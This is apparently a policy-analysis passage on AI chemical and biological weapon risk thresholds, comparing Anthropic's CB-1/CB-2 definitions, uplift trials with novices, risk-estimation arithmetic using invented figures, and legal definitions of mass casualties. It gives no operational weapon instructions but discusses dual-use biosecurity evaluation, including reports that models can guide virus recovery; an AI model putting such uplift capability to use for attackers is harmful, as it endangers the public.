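The assessment of Mythos Preview gives Anthropic better support. It used the old wording, but Anthropic was already asking whether the model could replace an expert. According to *CB Threat Models*, the company concluded that the model could not, because it favoured complicated plans over practical ones and could not reliably tell workable approaches from unworkable ones. Anthropic also ran a trial in which participants planned a catastrophic biological scenario. Expert graders found no plan that was both highly improved by the model and credible to carry out. The company argued that CB-2 would be meaningless if it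 were the same as CB-1, which is a fair reason for CB-2 to require more than significant help.

The next major assessment supports the opposite conclusion. In June 2026, two weeks after the revision, Anthropic published a system card for Mythos 5. The company treated the model as having reached CB-1 and judged that it had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

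That finding comes very close to the old standard, under which a model had to "significantly help threat actors". Under that wording, Anthropic would probably have needed to argue that the weapons could not do far more harm than COVID-19. Under the new wording, Anthropic could accept that the model gave significant help and still place the model below CB-2.

The revision therefore changes the substance of the text, even if it matches how Anthropic had been using the threshold. Some parts became harder to meet, but by version 3.4 the harm floor had fallen from far beyond COVID-19 to about the same level. A model that could replace a specialist in developing a weapon of that scale would now cross CB-2, but might not have before.

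Other evidence suggests that Mythos 5 was also close to the new threshold. *claude fable 5 mythos 5*, a page on a personal wiki, describes a tabletop study from the system card in which teams of generalist biologists using the model outperformed teams of specialists. If that summary is accurate, the model could make up for some missing expertise. However, the specialists may not have been among the few hundred best in the world, and plans that look good on paper may still fail in a laboratory.

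The CB-2 verdict makes less practical difference than one might expect. Crossing the threshold would commit Anthropic to applying protections at least as strong as those for CB-1 to a wider range of uses, identifying the most worrying routes to a novel weapon, and sharing policy advice with governments. Anthropic recommends much tougher security across the industry at this level, but does not promise to provide it alone.

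Anthropic had already widened its filters for Fable 5, the other model in the June system card. SOCRadar, a security company, reports that concern about well-resourced actors led Anthropic to extend the filters beyond a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. In a post on these safeguards, Anthropic admitted that they were stricter than ideal and sometimes blocked harmless requests. The company thus took much of the precaution that CB-2 calls for without declaring that a model had crossed that threshold.

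### Biological trials

The best laboratory evidence on novices suggests that the models of 2025 gave modest help at most. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. The trial randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

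Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks represented making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus used in place of a dangerous one. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with a model did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without one (6.6%).

With so few successes, the trial cannot show that the models were useless. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the true effect could have been anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without a model and 40% with one. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

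The partial results were more favourable to the models. People with a model did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without one, a difference just short of statistical significance. In an analysis after the trial that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that having a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

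The models were good at giving step-by-step instructions but often recommended the wrong materials or DNA sequences. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico gave a more positive result but much weaker evidence. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large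 in its favour about one time in four.

The researchers helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates are weak evidence of what novices could do alone. For the group without a model, the paper reports three successes out of five after a second attempt, but its description implies two. Romero-Severson and colleagues called the study a pilot and recommended that future studies focus on how models help people and put less emphasis on statistical significance.

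Models helped novices far more with work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a three-and-a-half-fold increase. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

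Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long virology problem for which everyone received the key scientific paper, so people without a model had less searching to do. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with models scored 27.7%, above the experts' 22.2%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use models.

| Trial | People | Work | Success with a model | Success without |
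|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | One laboratory procedure, first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Problems on a computer | Over 17% | About 5% |

The difference between computer and laboratory work matters for CB-1, which requires a model to help someone produce and use a weapon. A tester who saw only the result from Zhang and colleagues might conclude that novices were close to that point, but the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that many would still fail in the laboratory. Both trials concern biology, so even within one class of weapon, the assessment depends heavily on the kind of task.

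All three trials used models from 2025 or earlier. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, reports that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus in the laboratory. This suggests that some of the errors that held people back in 2025 have become less common, though it doesn't prove that a novice could follow the guidance.

Trials with 2026 models, such as Anthropic's exercises with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, have tested plans and answers instead of laboratory work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes another small trial, which found no gain over a comparable model that anyone can download. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with a 2026 model, so the best experiment on novices is also out of date.

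### Chemical evidence

Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of AI uplift in chemistry. The nearest equivalent is the chemical part of the study by Gupta and colleagues, which provides a single result about one model. It found no uplift in the science of the written plans. When participants used the model to revise an existing plan, practical aspects such as avoiding the police improved by nearly enough to count as material.

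Other developers have relied on much less. For biological weapons, the testers of Beam examined the model's knowledge, its performance on longer tasks, its refusals and its effect on human participants. For chemical weapons, they relied on a public set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry and recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer, so it did not have to explain anything. The *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges that this measures knowledge and that a high score would not by itself demonstrate an ability to make or use a chemical weapon.

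Anthropic's published evidence is also mostly about biology, although its public verdict covers both biological and chemical weapons. *CB Threat Models* describes tests of Mythos Preview that include virology tasks, trials with PhD-level biologists and work with a company that models genetic sequences. It names no chemical tests, though Anthropic may have run some that the notes omit.

A joint label can therefore let testers use biological results in place of chemical ones, as OpenAI does openly when it uses biological tests as indicators for the whole category. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, specialists rated the same model's instruction as expert-level far more often in chemistry than in biology, which is a reason to doubt that this substitution works. The researchers concluded that testers must evaluate each class independently.

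The harm from substituting biology tests for chemistry tests depends on the result. Suppose that Alder, the hypothetical developer, gets worrying scores in biology and adds filters for both classes. Some chemists lose useful answers, but the public is no less safe. If Alder instead gets low scores in biology and releases its model without filters, it releases a model that nobody has checked for its ability to help a poisoner. A worrying score in either class should be enough to trigger safeguards for both, but Alder should need low scores in both before it calls a model safe.

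The missing chemical evidence matters less for Anthropic's strongest models, because the company already treats them as having reached CB-1 and filters chemical questions. It matters more for developers whose models fall below their thresholds, since they may release those models with no special protection.

### Actor, novelty and weapon class

Dividing the risk by actor has a practical advantage, because the actor affects both the test and the safeguard. A novice may fail at basic laboratory technique, so a tester can set a harmless practical task. An expert team can already do such tasks, so the tester has to find out whether the model can solve problems the team cannot. A filter that stops most novices may not stop a team with money and months to spend getting around it. Biology and chemistry need different questions and graders, but the filters, identity checks and security are largely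 the same.

AI's benefit to people with some training may be the hardest to estimate. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university training in biology could gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and spot bad answers. Hong and colleagues found no clear effect of earlier biology experience on performance in the cell-growing task, but nearly all their participants had very little experience, so the trial provides little evidence about people with degrees. CB-1 includes people with undergraduate science degrees, so trials of beginners may understate the help that CB-1 is meant to detect.

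Anthropic's thresholds also cover only people with basic training who seek known weapons and well-resourced teams that seek novel ones. A skilled team that wants a known weapon fits neither. Aum Shinrikyo was such a team, and its chemists made an agent that armies had known for decades. A model able to help those chemists would probably help some novices too, and a filter can block a dangerous question no matter who asks it. But a developer that tested only for CB-1 and CB-2 might never measure how much faster a group like Aum could work with the model's help.

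Novelty is a useful threshold mainly for biological weapons. People may have no immunity to a new pathogen, and existing vaccines and drugs may not work against it, so the possible harm is much greater than with a familiar disease. A new poison might be harder to detect or treat, but each victim would still have to receive a dose of it.

The type of actor is a better guide than weapon class for choosing a model's safeguards, though weapon class is still the better guide for deciding what evidence testers should collect. Biological and chemical weapons can share a threshold if the developer reports a separate result for each. Anthropic could report separate results in its next system card without changing the wording of CB-1.

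## Can a definition by harm be tested?

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold describes what a model can do and compares the possible harm with that of COVID-19. Testers can check the first part by grading the model's work, but they cannot measure the harm without causing it. Any harm floor has this problem, because it is set in deaths or dollars, while tests measure answers, written plans or steps that people complete in a laboratory. To connect test results to the floor, someone has to estimate how often people would attack, how often they would succeed and how much harm each successful attack would do.

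### From a test result to a number of deaths

The estimate starts with the number of people who could use the model for an attack and the share of them who try in a given year. It also needs the chance of success with and without the model, and the number of deaths from each success. The deaths that the model adds per year are then:

people × attempts per person × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × deaths per success

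Suppose that Alder, the hypothetical developer, makes the following estimate for a new model. All the figures are invented. Two million people know enough to use the model's advice, and one in a million of them attempts an attack each year, so there are two attempts a year. An attempt succeeds 1% of the time without the model and 3% of the time with it, and a successful attack kills 500 people. Attacks therefore kill an average of 10 people a year without the model (2 × 0.01 × 500) and 30 with it (2 × 0.03 × 500), so the model adds an average of 20 deaths a year.

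| Change to one invented input | Deaths a year without the model | Deaths a year with it | Deaths added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 20 million people, not 2 million | 100 | 300 | 200 |
| One in 10 million attempts an attack, not one in a million | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5,000 deaths per success, not 500 | 100 | 300 | 200 |
| 30% success with the model, not 3% | 10 | 300 | 290 |

A tenfold change in one input changes the estimate at least tenfold, and errors in several inputs multiply. If Alder's figures for people, attempts and deaths per success were each ten times too low, the model would actually add 20,000 deaths a year, or one death every 50 years if they were each ten times too high.

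The ratio is much steadier. In every row except the last, the model triples the number of deaths, because errors in the assumed number of people, attempts or deaths per success affect both sides of the comparison equally. Testers can therefore learn something about how much a model helps without knowing how many people it would kill, but a harm floor requires an estimate of the deaths.

A laboratory trial provides evidence about only part of the chance of success, since an attacker must also get materials and avoid the police. The other inputs have to come from education statistics, records of a few past plots, and guesswork. The model may change those inputs too. If easier attacks tempted two more people a year to try, there would be four attempts, and the model would add 50 deaths instead of 20.

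Alder would also have to decide whether to compare the floor with the deaths per attack or the average added deaths per year. Each successful attack in the example kills 500 people, which is above California's floor of 50 but below the thousands in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The average of 20 added deaths a year is below both. OpenAI's definition of severe harm specifies a size but no probability, and Stelling and colleagues gave the company a score of 0% on expressing its risk tolerance fully in numbers. SB 53 requires a "foreseeable and material risk" of a large incident but doesn't specify how probable a material risk is.

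### A published estimate for biological attacks

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for GovAI, is the fullest public attempt at such a calculation. It covers a single threat model, in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. Its six inputs are how many people have a given level of training, what share could make the virus in a laboratory, what share the authorities would still stop, what share would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill.

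Righetti then considers a future model that meets two conditions. In a randomised trial, it enables an additional 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. Experts also rate the attack plans it helps to write as satisfactory. Righetti estimates that, without added safeguards, such a model would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by such an attack from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

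The uncertainty is far larger than the sevenfold increase in the central estimate from the model's help. The 90% range for the higher figure runs from about 1,200 deaths a year to 305,000, a factor of roughly 250. Six specialists and five experienced forecasters reviewed the calculation and supplied their own inputs. Their central estimates rose from 2,000 deaths a year to 8,000 with the model's help, with a range of 550 to 250,000 for the higher figure.

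Even the central figures are not completely settled. The online abstract of GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* has the chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%, with about 10,000 expected deaths. Multiplying the full report's central chance of an epidemic by its central death toll of 2.5 million gives about 26,000 deaths a year, nearly twice the stated 14,000. This is probably not a mistake, because the stated figures come from simulations, and the middle values of simulated results need not multiply exactly. But a regulator enforcing a limit of 20,000 deaths a year would need to know which method to use.

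The inputs also include two assumptions that no laboratory trial could check. Righetti assumes, reasonably, that science graduates who could make the virus would be twice as likely to try in a given year if they had the model, and that people with doctorates in laboratory biology would be no more likely to try.

A trial can check the condition about graduates, and existing evidence suggests that the models of 2025 did not meet it. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 6.6% of the people without a model completed the core laboratory tasks. Even at the top of the trial's confidence interval, a model would have raised that to about 17%, a gain of just over ten percentage points. However, most participants had not yet graduated.

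Righetti concludes that a model meeting both conditions would cause "severe harm" as OpenAI defines it, and puts OpenAI's floor at $100 billion. The financial comparison is doubtful because OpenAI's wording is "hundreds of billions of dollars", but 12,000 added deaths a year would meet the alternative test of thousands of deaths. A deeper problem is that the floor measures only the size of the harm, while the model changes how likely the harm is. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would exceed OpenAI's floor whether or not a model had helped to cause it.

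### Expert estimates of success and harm

When records are scarce, analysts ask experts, who often disagree. Gupta and colleagues asked two kinds of specialists to estimate the chance that each attack plan would lead to mass casualties. For the biological plans written with a model's help, technical experts put the average chance at 2.6%, while specialists in terrorism and policing put it at 19.6%. The researchers used the lower figure. An estimate of deaths based on the higher one would have been more than seven times as large.

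The chemical estimates look odd compared with the historical record. Technical experts gave the plans an 11% chance of releasing the chemical and the same chance of causing mass casualties, which implies that almost every release would hurt at least 100 people. In the database of past plots that Gupta and colleagues used, attackers released a chemical in 214 cases, and only 11 of those attacks (5%) caused that many casualties. Part of the gap arises because the study's fictional attacker chose a crowded public event, while many real attackers had smaller aims. But the experts may also have overestimated how much harm a release would cause. The researchers acknowledge that such ratings are "necessarily projective rather than empirically grounded", since nobody is allowed to carry out the plans.

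Forecasts of whether attacks will happen at all have been no easier to judge. Righetti cites a 2005 survey in which experts estimated a 50% chance of a CBRN attack within five years. In 2007 insurgents in Iraq blew up trucks carrying chlorine, but the explosions caused most of the deaths. Whether the forecast came true depends on whether those attacks count as chemical, so it can't be scored without a definition by type.

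### What past attacks show about type and effect

Counting deaths after an attack is much easier than estimating them beforehand, and three well-known cases show how much a definition by effect can differ from a definition by type. The FBI counts five deaths and 17 illnesses from the anthrax letters of 2001, and 168 deaths from the Oklahoma City bomb of 1995. Japanese counts put deaths from the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo at 13, or 14 including a victim who died in 2020.

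| Attack | Weapon | Deaths | More than 50 deaths? | On the UN's 1948 list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, 1995 | Sarin | 13 or 14 | No | Yes |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Anthrax | 5 | No | Yes |
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | Truck bomb | 168 | Yes | No |

The two definitions classify all three attacks differently. If the threshold also counted injuries, as SB 53's does, the Tokyo attack would meet it. The anthrax letters might qualify on cost, because the FBI estimated the total damage at more than $1 billion, but it is unclear how much of that a court would treat as property damage.

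The results are similar in a larger sample, the database used by Gupta and colleagues, which contains 518 chemical, biological and radiological plots in which the plotters apparently meant to release something. Only 11 of them, about 2%, caused 100 or more casualties. Of the 89 biological plots, 23 led to the use of an agent and four caused ten or more casualties. Judging by past results, a weapon's inclusion on the CBRN list is a poor predictor of how much harm an attack with it will do.

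This record is weaker evidence against lists than it seems. The plots failed partly because the attackers lacked skill, which is what developers fear a model could supply. The worst biological attacks are also too rare to appear in a sample of 89. The Oklahoma City bomb killed far more people than the sarin did, but that does not show that a model would help a bomber more than it would help a poisoner. A list of weapons can reflect how much AI might help an attacker as well as how many people an attack might kill.

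The record also contains no natural cut-off for "mass casualties", and official documents offer little help. Three of the six families of official definitions that Seth Carus identified depend on mass destruction, mass casualties or mass disruption, so applying them requires knowing how many casualties count as "mass". The US Federal Emergency Management Agency, in a passage that the Frontier Model Forum quotes, defines a catastrophic incident by "extraordinary levels of mass casualties, damage, or disruption" but gives no number. Britain's risk register sets the threshold at more than 1,000 deaths, 20 times California's figure. None of the three attacks in the table killed enough people to count as catastrophic in Britain.

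The Frontier Model Forum says that AI developers have no standard quantitative definition of severity. It gives "tens of billions of dollars" as an example of large-scale economic damage, but OpenAI, one of its members, uses a figure about ten times as large.

### Five invented events under four definitions

None of the three attacks involved a radiological weapon, a cyberattack or an epidemic, so this comparison uses invented events. It applies two legal definitions, from the main federal crime of using a weapon of mass destruction (section 2332a) and California's SB 53, along with the 100-casualty floor from the study by Gupta and colleagues and the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In each event, the attackers act deliberately and a frontier model gives them expert-level help they could not have found elsewhere.

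| Invented event | Section 2332a | SB 53 | 100-casualty floor | OpenAI's severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical release kills 60 | Yes | Yes | Only if at least 40 more people are hurt | No |
| Radiological device kills 5 and causes $3 billion in contamination | Yes | Yes, if the contamination is property damage | Only if at least 100 people are hurt or dangerously exposed | No |
| Pathogen kills 20,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
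| Cyberattack directed by a person costs $2 billion | No | No | No | No |
| Truck bomb kills 150 | Yes | No | No | No |

The definitions classify the chemical release differently because they set different thresholds for harm. Section 2332a has no minimum, and 60 deaths are enough to meet SB 53's threshold, but OpenAI's definition requires thousands of people killed or gravely injured. The 100-casualty floor includes injured people, so the release would probably exceed it if all the injured were counted. In Tokyo, several hundred people needed treatment for each person who died.

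Whether the radiological attack counts as catastrophic depends on which harms the definition includes. Five deaths are too few for SB 53, but $3 billion is three times its financial threshold. In the text that AGORA reproduces, a building that nobody can safely enter probably counts as "damage to, or loss of, property", but its tenants' lost income may not. The 100-casualty threshold excludes financial losses, but the attack could meet it with very few deaths if enough people were dangerously exposed.

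Only the pathogen counts under all four definitions. SB 53 requires that the harm arise from "a single incident", and the release of the pathogen would be one. A developer might argue that deaths spread over many months do not meet this requirement, but they would still arise from that release.

All four definitions exclude the cyberattack. Section 2332a covers no weapon that consists only of software. The 100-casualty floor applies only to CBRN weapons, and OpenAI's floor is at least 100 times the $2 billion loss. SB 53 excludes the attack because a person directed it. If the model had acted without supervision, whether SB 53 covered the attack would depend on what losses made up the $2 billion. If $1.2 billion of it was a fall in the victim's share price, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists among the bill's exclusions, the remaining $800 million would not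 meet the bill's threshold.

The same cyberattack would probably meet the lower threshold in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI could also use the cybersecurity category of its Preparedness Framework to restrict a model that made such attacks possible, even though this attack would not meet that document's definition of severe harm.

Section 2332a is the only one of the four definitions that includes the truck bomb, because it covers ordinary explosives. The deaths alone would meet SB 53's death threshold and the 100-casualty floor, but both definitions also limit the means of attack. OpenAI's definition of severe harm does not limit the means, but 150 deaths are too few to meet it.

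If OpenAI adopted California's thresholds for severe harm and continued not to restrict the means, all five events would count. SB 53 excludes the truck bomb and the cyberattack only because of its list of means.

The table is easy to fill in because the outcome of each event is already known. A developer deciding whether to release a model knows only how it performed in tests, not how many people its misuse might kill.

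### Using harm to choose the list and capability to trigger action

Most developers with safety policies use harm to decide which risks to cover and a written description of a capability to decide when to act. The Frontier Model Forum chooses risks by features that largely match OpenAI's criteria for Tracked Categories, except for measurability. One feature is that the harm could be severe and widespread, and a death toll or a sum of money helps to decide whether a risk qualifies. The developer then writes a threshold, such as meaningful help to a novice making a biological weapon, and testers look for that help without counting deaths.

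In its brief on thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum calls capability thresholds "an effective compromise" between limits on computing power and limits on risk, because developers can use them while estimates of risk remain uncertain. The Forum also concedes that a capability threshold used alone may not account for how people would use a system after release. The same ability is more dangerous in a model that anyone can download than in one that only approved laboratories can use.

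This arrangement makes the harm floor testable in a limited sense. Analysts have to show only that the class of misuse could plausibly kill 1,000 people, not that a given model would. They can argue this from epidemiology, past accidents and the properties of a weapon. Testers can then check whether a model has the relevant capability. The weakness is that a developer can set the capability threshold too high or too low for the harm it is supposed to prevent, and no test result would reveal the error.

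### The case for explicit risk thresholds

Some researchers want developers to state that connection in numbers, as a risk threshold, which is a limit on how likely a harm of a given size may become. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give examples from other industries. In American aviation, a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI threshold might forbid a release that raised the chance of a specified cyberattack by more than a fixed number of percentage points.

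Koessler and colleagues argue that such limits would make it harder for a company to decide after a bad result that the risk was acceptable. Limits would also let a company divide its safety budget consistently. This second benefit matters when deciding how wide a threshold should be. If Alder estimated expected harm for every class of weapon in the same units, instead of using words such as "significant" and "severe", it could compare a small chance of a nuclear attack with a larger chance of a radiological one.

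A risk threshold can also help a developer choose a capability threshold. The invented figures for Alder assume two attempts a year, a 1% chance of success without the model and 500 deaths per success. If Alder decides to accept no more than five added deaths a year, the model may raise the chance of success to 1.5% at most. Koessler and colleagues recommend setting the risk threshold first and deriving the capability threshold from it, and note that American nuclear regulators already use risk limits to decide which safety measures are adequate.

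But the uncertainty in the estimate carries over into the capability threshold. If attempts are ten times rarer than Alder thought, the model could raise the chance of success to 6% within the same limit of five deaths. The threshold affects how large a trial must be. The trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 participants. By a standard formula, a trial would need roughly 15,000 to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5%, but about 400 to detect a rise from 1% to 6%.

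### Whether the estimates can bind anyone

Opponents of binding risk thresholds reply that nobody can estimate these risks well enough to enforce a limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sensibly proposes that a threshold should be specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict on a model. The estimates for biological attacks are far too imprecise to meet that standard. Two careful analysts could estimate the expected deaths at 2,000 and 200,000 a year, and both figures would be within the published range.

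Better data would help, but it probably won't be available soon. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that uncertain biological data, differences between places and environments, and unwritten laboratory skills make it harder to set credible baselines and to quantify how much AI adds. Many of them still thought that meaningful reductions in risk were possible now, so uncertainty about the number of deaths is a poor reason to delay safeguards.

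A binding limit would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates, as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge. Alder could cut its estimate by 90% by assuming that one person in 10 million would attempt an attack instead of one in a million. An outside reviewer could call the new assumption optimistic but would struggle to prove it wrong, because attempts are so rare. Companies could manipulate a capability threshold too, for example by using an easy test, but reviewers with access to the model can repeat a test.

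These objections rule out a fixed limit on expected deaths as the only basis for a release decision, but Koessler and colleagues do not propose one. They want risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them, and want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds until the estimates improve. The objections are much weaker against publishing an estimate, because a developer that picks a capability threshold has already made assumptions about how many people would misuse the model and how much harm they would do. Outside experts cannot dispute the word "meaningful" in the way they could dispute published assumptions. If Alder published its own, a police analyst could challenge the number of attempts and an epidemiologist the number of deaths.

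Somebody would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and better data will not answer that question. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide, because it means weighing possible deaths against a model's benefits and the cost of safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says that companies should not settle these trade-offs without public discussion. In SB 53, California's lawmakers specified how large a catastrophe must be but left each developer to judge how small a chance of one it can ignore.
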